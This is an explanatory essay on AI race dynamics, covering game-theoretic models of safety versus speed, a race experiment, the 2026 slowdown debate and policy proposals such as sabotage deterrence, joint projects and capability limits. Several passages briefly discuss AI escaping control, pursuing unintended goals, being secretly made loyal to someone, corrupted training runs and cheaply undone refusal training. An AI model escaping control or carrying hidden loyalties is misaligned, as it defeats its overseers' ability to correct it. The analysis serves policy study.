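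A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, each of n teams chooses:

s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

Safety falls as the number of teams rises because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. A team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it gives up little by skipping precautions. The table shows the model's results for e = 1 and µ = 2, where µ = 2 means that the range of skill is twice as large as the advantage from dropping every precaution.

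| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with 2 teams | Risk of disaster with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of skill levels is dangerous here because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners to compensate, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts corners to stay ahead. Less enmity between teams lowers the risk. For example, halving enmity (e) cuts the risk from 60% to 20% when there are five teams with no information about skill. Adding teams can also lower the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. When the importance of skill (µ) is 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

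*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed, and the resulting AGI is more dangerous.

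In their model, the expected value of achieving AGI also turns from positive to negative once the number of firms passes a critical level. Firms keep racing anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose that the first firm to build AGI gains 100 if the system is safe, and that a catastrophe costs every firm 400. With three firms, the risk of catastrophe is 10%, so reaching AGI first is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50. With ten firms, each rushing more, the risk is 30%, and reaching AGI first is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50. But a firm that dropped out would still face an expected loss of 120 from the other nine firms' race. Staying in gives it a one-in-ten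 chance of being first, which reduces its expected loss to 113. Each firm therefore does better by staying in, even though all ten would be better off if none of them built AGI.

The critical number also affects which policies work. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it also makes AGI safer, because they spend part of the extra money on precautions, but when there are many, it makes AGI more dangerous. A tax on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe when there are few firms. The model also suggests that a firm that could credibly commit to caution would lead its competitors to slow down, and that a cautious public project could have a similar effect.

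### When rivals have to race

Other models disagree about whether two states could stop racing if they wanted to. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, imagine two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI receives A, and the other receives B. A country at the normal pace has a chance x of beating one that accelerates. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. Accelerating is then the better choice regardless of what the rival does if:

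(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 20%, the left side is 24. If c is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate even though both would prefer a slower race. If c is 40, they are in a coordination game, and neither has a reason to accelerate as long as the other holds back. Which game they are in depends on how both countries weigh the prize for coming first against the shared danger.

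When the model covers many rounds, ordinary profits from existing AI also matter. Suppose c is 10, and each country picks a pace and keeps to it. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, restraint lasts only if profits per round are about 1.6 higher at the normal pace than when accelerating. At a 50% chance, they must be 14 higher, so restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

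Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to winning. Changing one number in their example, shown in the right-hand column below, turns it into a prisoner's dilemma.

| What happens | Value to this state in a prisoner's dilemma | Value to this state in a trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
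| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| Only this state races | 12 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the trust dilemma, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it should race even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. Which dilemma applies depends on how much a state gains by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman think the gain is small because any system able to overpower a great power's military could also provoke a war, escape control or let a few people overthrow their own government. Someone who thinks a government could manage those dangers would consider the gain much larger.

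Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. Two states are already racing, and each must decide whether to deploy AGI first. The AGI is safe with probability π and brings the leader a prize V. Otherwise both states suffer a ruin of size D. Deployment costs I. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

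follower: −(1 − π)D

The ruin term is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. A state prefers to lead whenever V > I/π, but leading is profitable only if V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the gap between these two thresholds the "suicide region". If π = 80%, I = 10 and D = 500, a state will deploy for any prize above 12.5 but should expect a loss on any prize below 137.5. Raising D to 5,000 lifts the second threshold to about 1,263 and leaves the first unchanged.

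In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that waits can expect to survive. The ruin term then appears only in the attacker's payoff, so a larger D makes an attack less attractive. Tan's result depends on the assumption that waiting does not reduce the danger, because the rival will deploy an equally risky system anyway. If the rival would wait too, the size of the ruin again affects the decision.

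Tan also considers a state that believes it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it puts the chance of a safe outcome at 80% if it deploys first and 70% if its rival does. With D = 500, it expects going first to cut its loss by 50, so it would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Both states could believe they are the more careful one, though at least one of them would be wrong.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one state to be ahead. They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing and none from pausing. Depending on the size of the lead, the value of winning, the cost of catastrophe and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, the two states end up in one of four "worlds":

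- In Safe Harmony, both pause because a catastrophe would cost far more than victory is worth.
- In Preemption, both race because they fear a rival's victory more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to, and race if it does not.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

A close race is dangerous in this model because a small gain in speed can decide who wins. A pause is possible mainly because a catastrophe can be worse for a state than losing to its rival. If losing were always at least as bad as a catastrophe, Trust and Subversion would disappear from the model.

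Rivals who can observe and respond to each other may also restrain themselves without a treaty. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, while safety research advances steadily. They face a risk of disaster whenever the better system gets ahead of that research. The firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high, the leader pauses to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last. Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm can build up a large lead before its rival notices.

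This result differs from the earlier finding that information is dangerous because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's sprint, which makes sprinting less worthwhile. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to be less safe.

### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played a simple race game in pairs as competing technology companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Safe earned 1 point against a safe opponent and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while Unsafe earned 2.4 and 2 respectively. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had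 a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points.

A player who won or tied could still lose everything in a "setback". The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. At 60%, for example, someone who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance of a setback.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those facing 60%, and a separate test of risk appetite did not predict players' choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. When a player was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by a factor of about 1.8.

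The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048). Without a control for the player's first move, the effect was smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.113). Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe opponent took slightly more risks when they were ahead. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that people would have been more careful without one.

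### Accidents and attacks

The experiment involved no deliberate harm, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Most of the models also leave out deliberate harm. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster happens when the winner's system fails. Roussel and colleagues consider the loss of control over superintelligence, and Tan considers an AGI with goals its makers never intended. Abraham and colleagues include the misuse of AI to create weapons of mass destruction, but they combine it with accidents in a single loss that both countries bear equally.

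A deliberate attacker chooses the victim, expects to gain from the harm and can avoid it by not attacking. If AGI let a country conquer its rival, the conquest would be part of the prize, A, rather than the shared cost, c. A deliberate attack resembles Tan's nuclear standoff more than Tan's AGI race, because the prospect of ruin can deter the attacker as long as the victim can retaliate. Racing could therefore make accidents much more likely without making attacks any more likely.

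*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is an exception because the United States and China can deliberately harm each other in its models. In the simplest version, both would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but each sabotages the other. The situation becomes less stable if AGI might produce "wonder weapons" or if either side can strike pre-emptively.

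Besides provoking a war to stop the leader, racing could lead to deliberate harm in at least three ways. Companies might weaken their safeguards against malicious customers, governments might build weapons because they suspect a rival of doing so, and armies might let machines decide when to attack.

### Safeguards against malicious customers

A company's safety budget funds work to prevent harmful use as well as accidents. Staff check whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, investigate suspicious customers and protect the model from thieves. Shifting money towards speed in a race could weaken these defences too. Governments may add to the pressure. Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that since 2022 many policymakers have come to believe that removing safety rules will help their countries dominate AI and so make them secure.

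Companies have stronger reasons to prevent misuse than to prevent extinction. The victims of a cyberattack can sue, and customers may leave a company whose product helped a criminal, but after an extinction no one would be left to sue. Racing should therefore weaken safeguards against misuse less than it weakens precautions against accidents that could cause extinction. Lawsuits deter a company less if its victims' courts cannot reach it.

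Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview shows that a company can hold back a dangerous product during a race, but Z.ai soon published a model with similar abilities. A malicious customer needs only one supplier, so the least careful company near the frontier matters more than the average one. A company that is behind may have a particular reason to publish its model, because free access can attract users who would otherwise choose a better system. Racing could therefore plausibly weaken safeguards, but none of these models or experiments measures by how much.

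### Building weapons because a rival might

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how suspicion can lead a state to keep arming against a rival that has stopped. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. It then secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to do civilian pharmaceutical work. By the late 1980s, the programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked with anthrax, plague and smallpox.

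Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States was giving up biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections, so it gave them no way to check. According to Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, US intelligence had also fed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme.

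Fear of the United States was only one cause of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), describe how the molecular biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov and his allies promoted military uses of the new genetics. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's, and weapons work was a good way to get money for it. The supposed American threat may therefore have served partly to justify a programme that influential people wanted for other reasons.

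Nobody has confirmed that the Soviet Union ever used its biological weapons in war. The programme's deadliest known accident happened in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The case is good evidence that suspicion of a rival can help create the means of mass killing, but not that a state with such weapons will use them. Still, building them makes it possible for someone to use or steal them.

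AI could make the same mistake easier to make. A biological laboratory needs buildings, animals and fermenters, which a spy might notice. To find out whether a rival's AI is designing vaccines or pathogens, a government may have to see what researchers ask it to do. A state that really has stopped may be unable to prove it, as in 1972.

### Letting machines decide when to attack

Racing can also push armies to respond faster. Suppose one side's automated weapons can attack within a minute, while the other side's officers need ten minutes to approve a response. The slower side has a reason to remove its officers from the decision. Once both sides have done so, neither has an advantage, and both have lost a chance to catch mistakes.

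The chance for a person to catch a false alarm can be valuable. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false and told his superiors so. Sunlight reflected from clouds had set it off. Suppose a system produces one false alarm a year that would lead to an attack if nobody caught it, and officers catch 99% of them. Over 20 years, the chance of a mistaken attack is 18%, whereas without the officers the first false alarm would lead to one.

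A mistaken attack by an automated system is partly an accident, but the owner deliberately built a system that can kill many people without anyone's approval. Nuclear-armed states have less need for such a system if their forces would survive a first strike. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so rivals do not always feel compelled to automate. Keeping humans in control of drones and cyberweapons is harder, because a force that hesitates for a few minutes may lose the battle.

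### Whether a comfortable lead permits caution

Many people who accept that racing is dangerous still want their own side to get further ahead. An owner with a large lead could give up part of it for safety without losing. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this when everyone's skill is public. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. At e = 1, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the safety level from 20% to 80%. The leader in Roussel and colleagues' Subversion world pauses for a similar reason.

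Building such a lead may be much harder than using it well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that when one state races, its opponents become more likely to race too. According to an essay on the legal site Lawfare, competition over military AI has no end point, and rivals quickly copy the leader's discoveries, so a state that races ahead often speeds up its rivals. A leader that pauses also has to know how close its rivals are, and in the Subversion world the laggard uses the pause to catch up.

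A comfortable lead gives the leading owner time to test its AI systems, but it also makes rivals less able to retaliate. The owner could become more careful about building AI and less careful about using it against others. Someone who mainly fears accidents therefore has more reason to want a clear leader than someone who mainly fears conquest.

### The September 2026 slowdown debate

These arguments became a public dispute in September 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race on their own. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs" seemed absurd given the stakes. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had previously worked, of "gambling with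 our lives".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown on 12 September. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he warned that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He said one company acting alone would not be enough. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* reports that he proposed common standards for companies in democratic countries and verifiable agreements with China. He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against theft, so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

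President Trump rejected it the next day. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters, adding that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* reported that he said the government could "put guardrails" on AI but named none, and that he said winning would help to address the risks. He later called the companies' warnings "a hoax". His economic adviser Kevin Hassett was more receptive. The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’* quotes him calling Amodei's steps "actually pretty sensible" and AI safety a "solvable problem".

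Amodei and Trump both wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. Amodei wanted to use part of that lead to be more cautious, while Trump treated keeping the lead as a form of safety. Trump's position is strongest if the main danger is a hostile government with better AI. It does little to prevent accidents in American laboratories or misuse of American systems by Americans.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, suspected the companies of seeking rules that would hold back newer competitors. He said that any company frightened by its unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission, and pointed out that companies could face huge legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model offers another explanation, that a firm may sincerely want rules that bind everyone because it would lose ground by slowing down alone.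 Such a firm could also be acting out of self-interest, so its request for regulation does not show which motive matters more.

Fudenberg and Koh's model partly supports Sacks's proposal. In it, firms can restrain themselves without government intervention if the risk of disaster is high enough and each can see what the other is doing. But real companies keep some of their best models private, which makes voluntary restraint less likely to last.

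A slowdown would probably do more to prevent accidents than attacks. It could give software companies time to fix flaws before criminals get better tools, and give laboratories time to improve their safeguards. But a government that already wants to use AI for weapons or repression could continue with the models it has.

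## Proposals for keeping one owner or several from destructive use

A slowdown alone would leave owners with most of their reasons to attack one another. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 are meant to change those reasons. States could threaten to sabotage any rival that gets too far ahead, or the leader could try to prove that it is harmless. Rivals could also merge their projects, make their societies harder to hurt, or agree on a limit to how capable anyone's AI may become. Most of these measures weaken one motive for destructive use but could strengthen another.

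### Sabotaging a state that tries to dominate

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state bids aggressively to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might secretly corrupt a training run or, at the extreme, bomb data centres. A state that expects sabotage should see little point in bidding. The rivals have a reason to act whether or not the leading state can control its AI, because a superintelligence would threaten their survival in either case.

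Under MAIM, several great powers would stay strong enough to check one another. An owner acting for gain would lose its chance at the largest prize, a "strategic monopoly" that would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at its mercy. MAIM might not stop a state from seeking what Hendrycks and colleagues call "subnuclear dominance", for example through a cyberweapon that could destroy a country's infrastructure but not its nuclear missiles. Threats of sabotage do not deter terrorists, so the strategy includes separate measures, such as tracking AI chips and guarding model weights against theft.

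Hendrycks and colleagues both describe and recommend MAIM. They say that the AI powers are already in this situation, and that governments should make it more stable. Delaney treats these as separate claims and breaks the descriptive one into three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives each a probability that assumes the ones before it:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
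- China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM will restrain the United States. They also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States does not back down. Some of those cases could end in war, while in others American companies might rebuild in better-protected places.

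Someone could accept the description and still reject the recommendation. Suppose threats of sabotage cut the chance that one state comes to dominate the world from 30% to 10%, but add a 5% chance of nuclear war. The threats are worthwhile only if domination would be at least a quarter as bad as nuclear war. If the likely dominant state were the United States, officials in Washington and Beijing would probably disagree about whether it would be.

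### Objections to MAIM

Another problem for MAIM is that it has no clear threshold for a preventive attack. Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that a leader could enlarge its data centres and training runs a little at a time. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states would have to act well before a rival had superintelligence, because sabotage after that point might come too late.

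Delaney also gives two counterarguments. The first is that vague limits can deter. Russia, for example, is careful near NATO's borders even though it doesn't know exactly which incursion would get an aircraft shot down. The second is that a saboteur would probably start with cyberattacks, which would show the leader where the limit was while there was still time to negotiate.

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticise MAIM, doubting that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Suppose a rival makes a real bid for dominance in 2% of years, and a spy agency detects 90% of real bids but raises a false alarm in 10% of the other years. When the agency raises an alarm, it has only about a 16% chance of being right. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*,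 Mazarr repeats the commentary's warning that MAIM could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The RAND critics also find the threat hard to believe. They say neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that computing power is still concentrated in relatively few places. China might also hide malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim to have done so, which could leave the United States unable to trust its own model for military work.

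If such methods failed, a determined saboteur would have to escalate. Delaney lists possible steps, from cyberattacks through assassinations and missile strikes to nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which could destroy electronics across the continental United States. A state that went that far to prevent destructive use might kill more people than its rival's AI would have.

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Each superpower was safe because it could retaliate after an attack, so neither needed to attack first. Under MAIM, each side has to be ready to attack a rival that has not yet attacked anyone.

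In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer critics such as Rehman and colleagues, who had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". They reply that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that a rival who threatens to stop it is defending itself and the balance of power. They concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expect norms to change as states recognise the stakes. They also assume that Chinese analysts understand the strategic importance of AI as well as American ones do.

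This is a good answer to the objection that sabotage would be aggression. It helps much less with false alarms, because a strike that would be justified against a real bid for dominance kills just as many people if there was no such bid.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reduce these dangers by announcing in advance how they would escalate, letting rivals see into data centres and building those centres far from cities. Delaney adds that a supporter of MAIM might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was happening and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. But a data centre that Chinese spies can enter may also be open to criminals who want to steal a model. The measures that make MAIM safer between states could therefore undermine the part of the strategy meant to prevent malicious use.

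### Proving that a leader will show restraint

Patell and Guest accept that one country may get far ahead and ask how it could make its lead less frightening. They propose that the United States try to convince its adversaries that it would never use AI to threaten their survival, even if it easily could. A rival that expects to survive has less reason to attack first. But the promise faces the same commitment problem that makes preventive war possible, because rivals would have to keep believing it after the United States no longer needed anyone's goodwill.

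A government can make a promise more believable with a costly signal, an action whose costs would deter a government that intended to break the promise. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of signal by when the cost arises and whether the government can avoid it.

| Kind of signal | When the government pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public vow that would be embarrassing to break |
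| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending money on a mobilisation |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base in an ally's territory |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its promise | Assets placed in escrow |

Sunk costs and instalment costs work badly as reassurance here. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 50 to a restrained government. An aggressive government values peace just as much, but also expects to gain 200 by dominating its rivals later, so avoiding the war is worth 250 to it. The aggressive government would therefore pay any price that the restrained one would pay to reassure its rivals, and the rivals would learn nothing from seeing either pay.

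Tying hands is more promising because the penalty falls only on a government that breaks its word. In the same example, a penalty above 200 would make even the aggressive government keep its promise. But the power-shift problem remains, because American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments may no longer be able to. The type-shift problem remains too, because a penalty of 250 might restrain today's president but not a successor who values domination at 500. The penalty therefore has to be very large and has to survive changes of government.

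An escrow arrangement would depend less on reputation. The United States would hand over valuable assets and lose them if it attacked its rivals' sovereignty. Patell and Guest consider this speculative but one of the better kinds of signal. One difficulty is finding someone who could hold the assets securely, because a country able to dominate the world could probably take them back.

A "foreclosure guarantee" would remove a country's option to dominate others with AI, rather than make that option less attractive. The United States, for example, might build only AI systems that lack the abilities needed for domination, or systems that refuse to help conquer another country even when their operators order them to. If rivals were sure that the guarantee worked, they would no longer have reason to fear that the United States would use AI to dominate them.

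Nobody knows how to guarantee that AI systems will refuse destructive uses. Developers still struggle to make systems refuse requests reliably, and someone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. Rivals would have to verify each other's known systems and be satisfied that no secret ones existed. A system that refused to design weapons could still make a scientific discovery that engineers turned into a weapon, or help build a successor without the same restrictions. A method that could bind every later generation of AI would also be dangerous, because a dictator could use it to make his own principles permanent.

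Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several weaker measures. Companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that define how a developer wants its AI to behave. Governments could set rules for who may use powerful systems internally and add technical limits to AI chips, though these limits may take years to develop. Regular diplomacy would help foreign governments notice if American intentions were changing.

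These measures could be enough if rivals doubt that the United States will ever be able to dominate them. If China would tolerate a 10% risk of conquest and saw only a 20% chance of a decisive American advantage, it could accept even a 50% chance that the United States would abuse that advantage. A rival that expected to catch up within five years would need a promise that lasted only that long.

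Restraint would mainly reduce rivals' fear. Patell and Guest define it narrowly, as not threatening another country's survival. A leading country could therefore keep its promise and still use AI to shut down a rival's ports in a trade dispute. Restraint also would not protect the leading country's own citizens or stop a terrorist. Reassurance could even help an aggressive country by persuading its rivals to wait until they were too weak to resist.

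### Merging rivals into one project

Governments could instead develop AGI together, so that former rivals jointly owned it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, argues that the first AGI project might become a world government without anyone planning it. The project's board would decide whose instructions the AGI follows. If AI then improved itself fast enough, the project could automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm every other country. The project could still choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to.

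Forethought does not know whether AI will improve that quickly, but thinks the possibility should affect how governments design a project. It prefers a project run by several governments to one run by a single government, and a government project to a private one. A company's AGI might by default answer to the chief executive, who could outwit or ignore the board. Forethought also thinks a government would probably take over a private project, hastily and without partners.

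A project run by several governments would be harder for an autocrat to capture than a project run by one. If each government has a 10% chance of becoming authoritarian, a project run by one government has a 10% chance of falling under authoritarian control. If five governments have equal votes and three must turn authoritarian to take over, the chance is about 0.9%. The real risk would be higher, because countries influence one another and democracies sometimes decline together.

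Voting rules also affect who could capture the project. Forethought opposes giving each country one vote, because about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power per person of the United States. It also opposes one vote per person, because AGI might let a country take control by multiplying its population, either by creating digital citizens or by using artificial wombs and robot child-carers. Forethought recommends fixed votes that give larger countries more weight.

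Weighted voting could still let one member dominate. If five members hold 45, 20, 15, 10 and 10% of the votes, the largest needs only one partner to pass a decision under majority rule, but at least two under a two-thirds rule. However, a two-thirds rule also lets the largest member block any decision, including an order to stop its own misuse of the system.

Whoever controls the machines could ignore the members' vote. If all the data centres were in one country, its army could seize them, and an engineer might have secretly made the AI loyal to someone long before then. Members could spread the machines across several countries and require keys from more than one government to run the best model. Anyone who overcame these protections and seized the project would have all the advantages of a sole owner, with no outside project strong enough to resist.

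Forethought suggests that the first rules should be temporary, as they were for Intelsat, an international satellite organisation. Governments founded Intelsat under interim agreements in 1964 and replaced them with permanent ones in 1973. But no member could have used Intelsat's satellites to conquer the others. A temporary arrangement for an AGI project also has the power-shift problem, because a country that had gained control of the project might refuse to renegotiate.

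Countries outside the project would be the most likely to attack it. Forethought warns that they might steal the model, take shortcuts on safety to catch up, or strike the project's facilities. If one government ran the project, other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips until they received access. A coalition that contained the whole chip supply chain would be much less vulnerable to this pressure, so it would frighten excluded countries more.

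Inviting every country would remove that problem, but Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies. It doubts that Washington would accept a global democracy, and cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a project. It also thinks that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters matters far more than going from there to eight billion. That may be right about the diversity of values in charge, but a nuclear-armed China might still not accept exclusion, so Forethought also wants outsiders to receive large benefits and credible promises that the project will respect their sovereignty.

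The United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear energy in 1946, called the Baruch Plan. An international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither government would accept being vulnerable during the transition, and the plan failed. A shared AI project would need to solve the same problem before one member had a decisive lead.

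### Making societies harder to hurt

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States prepare for danger regardless of who ends up with the best AI. In nuclear planning, a country "rides out" an attack by absorbing it and keeping the ability to respond, instead of launching its missiles as soon as it receives a warning. Under their strategy, which aims neither to win the AI race nor to slow it down, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons.

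An attacker gains less from hitting a country that can recover quickly, and a country that expects to recover has less reason to attack first out of fear. In the earlier example of two frightened owners, if resilience cut the loss from being attacked from 100 to 20, the risk of attack at which each should strike first would rise from 10% to 50%. A doubtful warning would then be much less likely to start a war.

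Mazarr proposes a similar strategy centred on resilience, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". It includes hiding and dispersing AI facilities, protecting power and water systems, and practising how to work when computers fail. The United States and China would also promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and each would watch the other's progress closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. The promises alone would not create trust, but Mazarr thinks they would be a basis for further agreements.

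Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. If so, no country will suddenly become able to dominate, and a more likely danger is a growing number of separate attacks and accidents. Resilience is well suited to that danger. It would be less useful if a breakthrough gave one country new weapons within months, because hardening a power grid takes years and nobody can harden it against an unknown weapon. Mazarr accepts that a single obvious threshold could change how governments behave.

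Other RAND researchers share his concern with preparation. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Jackson argues that resilience and risk management should be core parts of competitive national AI strategies. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), Predd, Baker and colleagues argue that people can keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI only if a global security system keeps rival powers stable enough to arrange it.

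Resilience is the easiest proposal to start because a country can pursue it without its rivals' agreement and without trusting them. It also helps against malicious attackers, who may not fear retaliation but do less damage to a hospital with good backups. Resilience weakens threats too, because a hospital that can treat patients without its network can refuse to pay a ransom.

However, rich countries could afford much more of this protection than poor ones, and a leader that felt safe at home might become bolder abroad. Hardened data centres would also make MAIM harder to carry out, so a government cannot fully adopt both strategies. A government protected from foreign attack may also still use AI against its own people.

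### Limiting how capable anyone's AI may become

The newest proposal would keep several owners but limit what each can build. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman support continued competition between companies, partly because it helps prevent a concentration of power. Under their two principles, as described in Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, with limits that could change over time, and each laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing the next limit.

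An agreed limit needs something to measure. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had suggested using perplexity along with other measurements. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text it has not seen. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and there are N tokens, then:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

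A lower number means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, while one that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appear below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI does not know what they will be. Nobody knows the level at which AI will become able to, say, design a new pathogen, so a limit cannot be set just above it.

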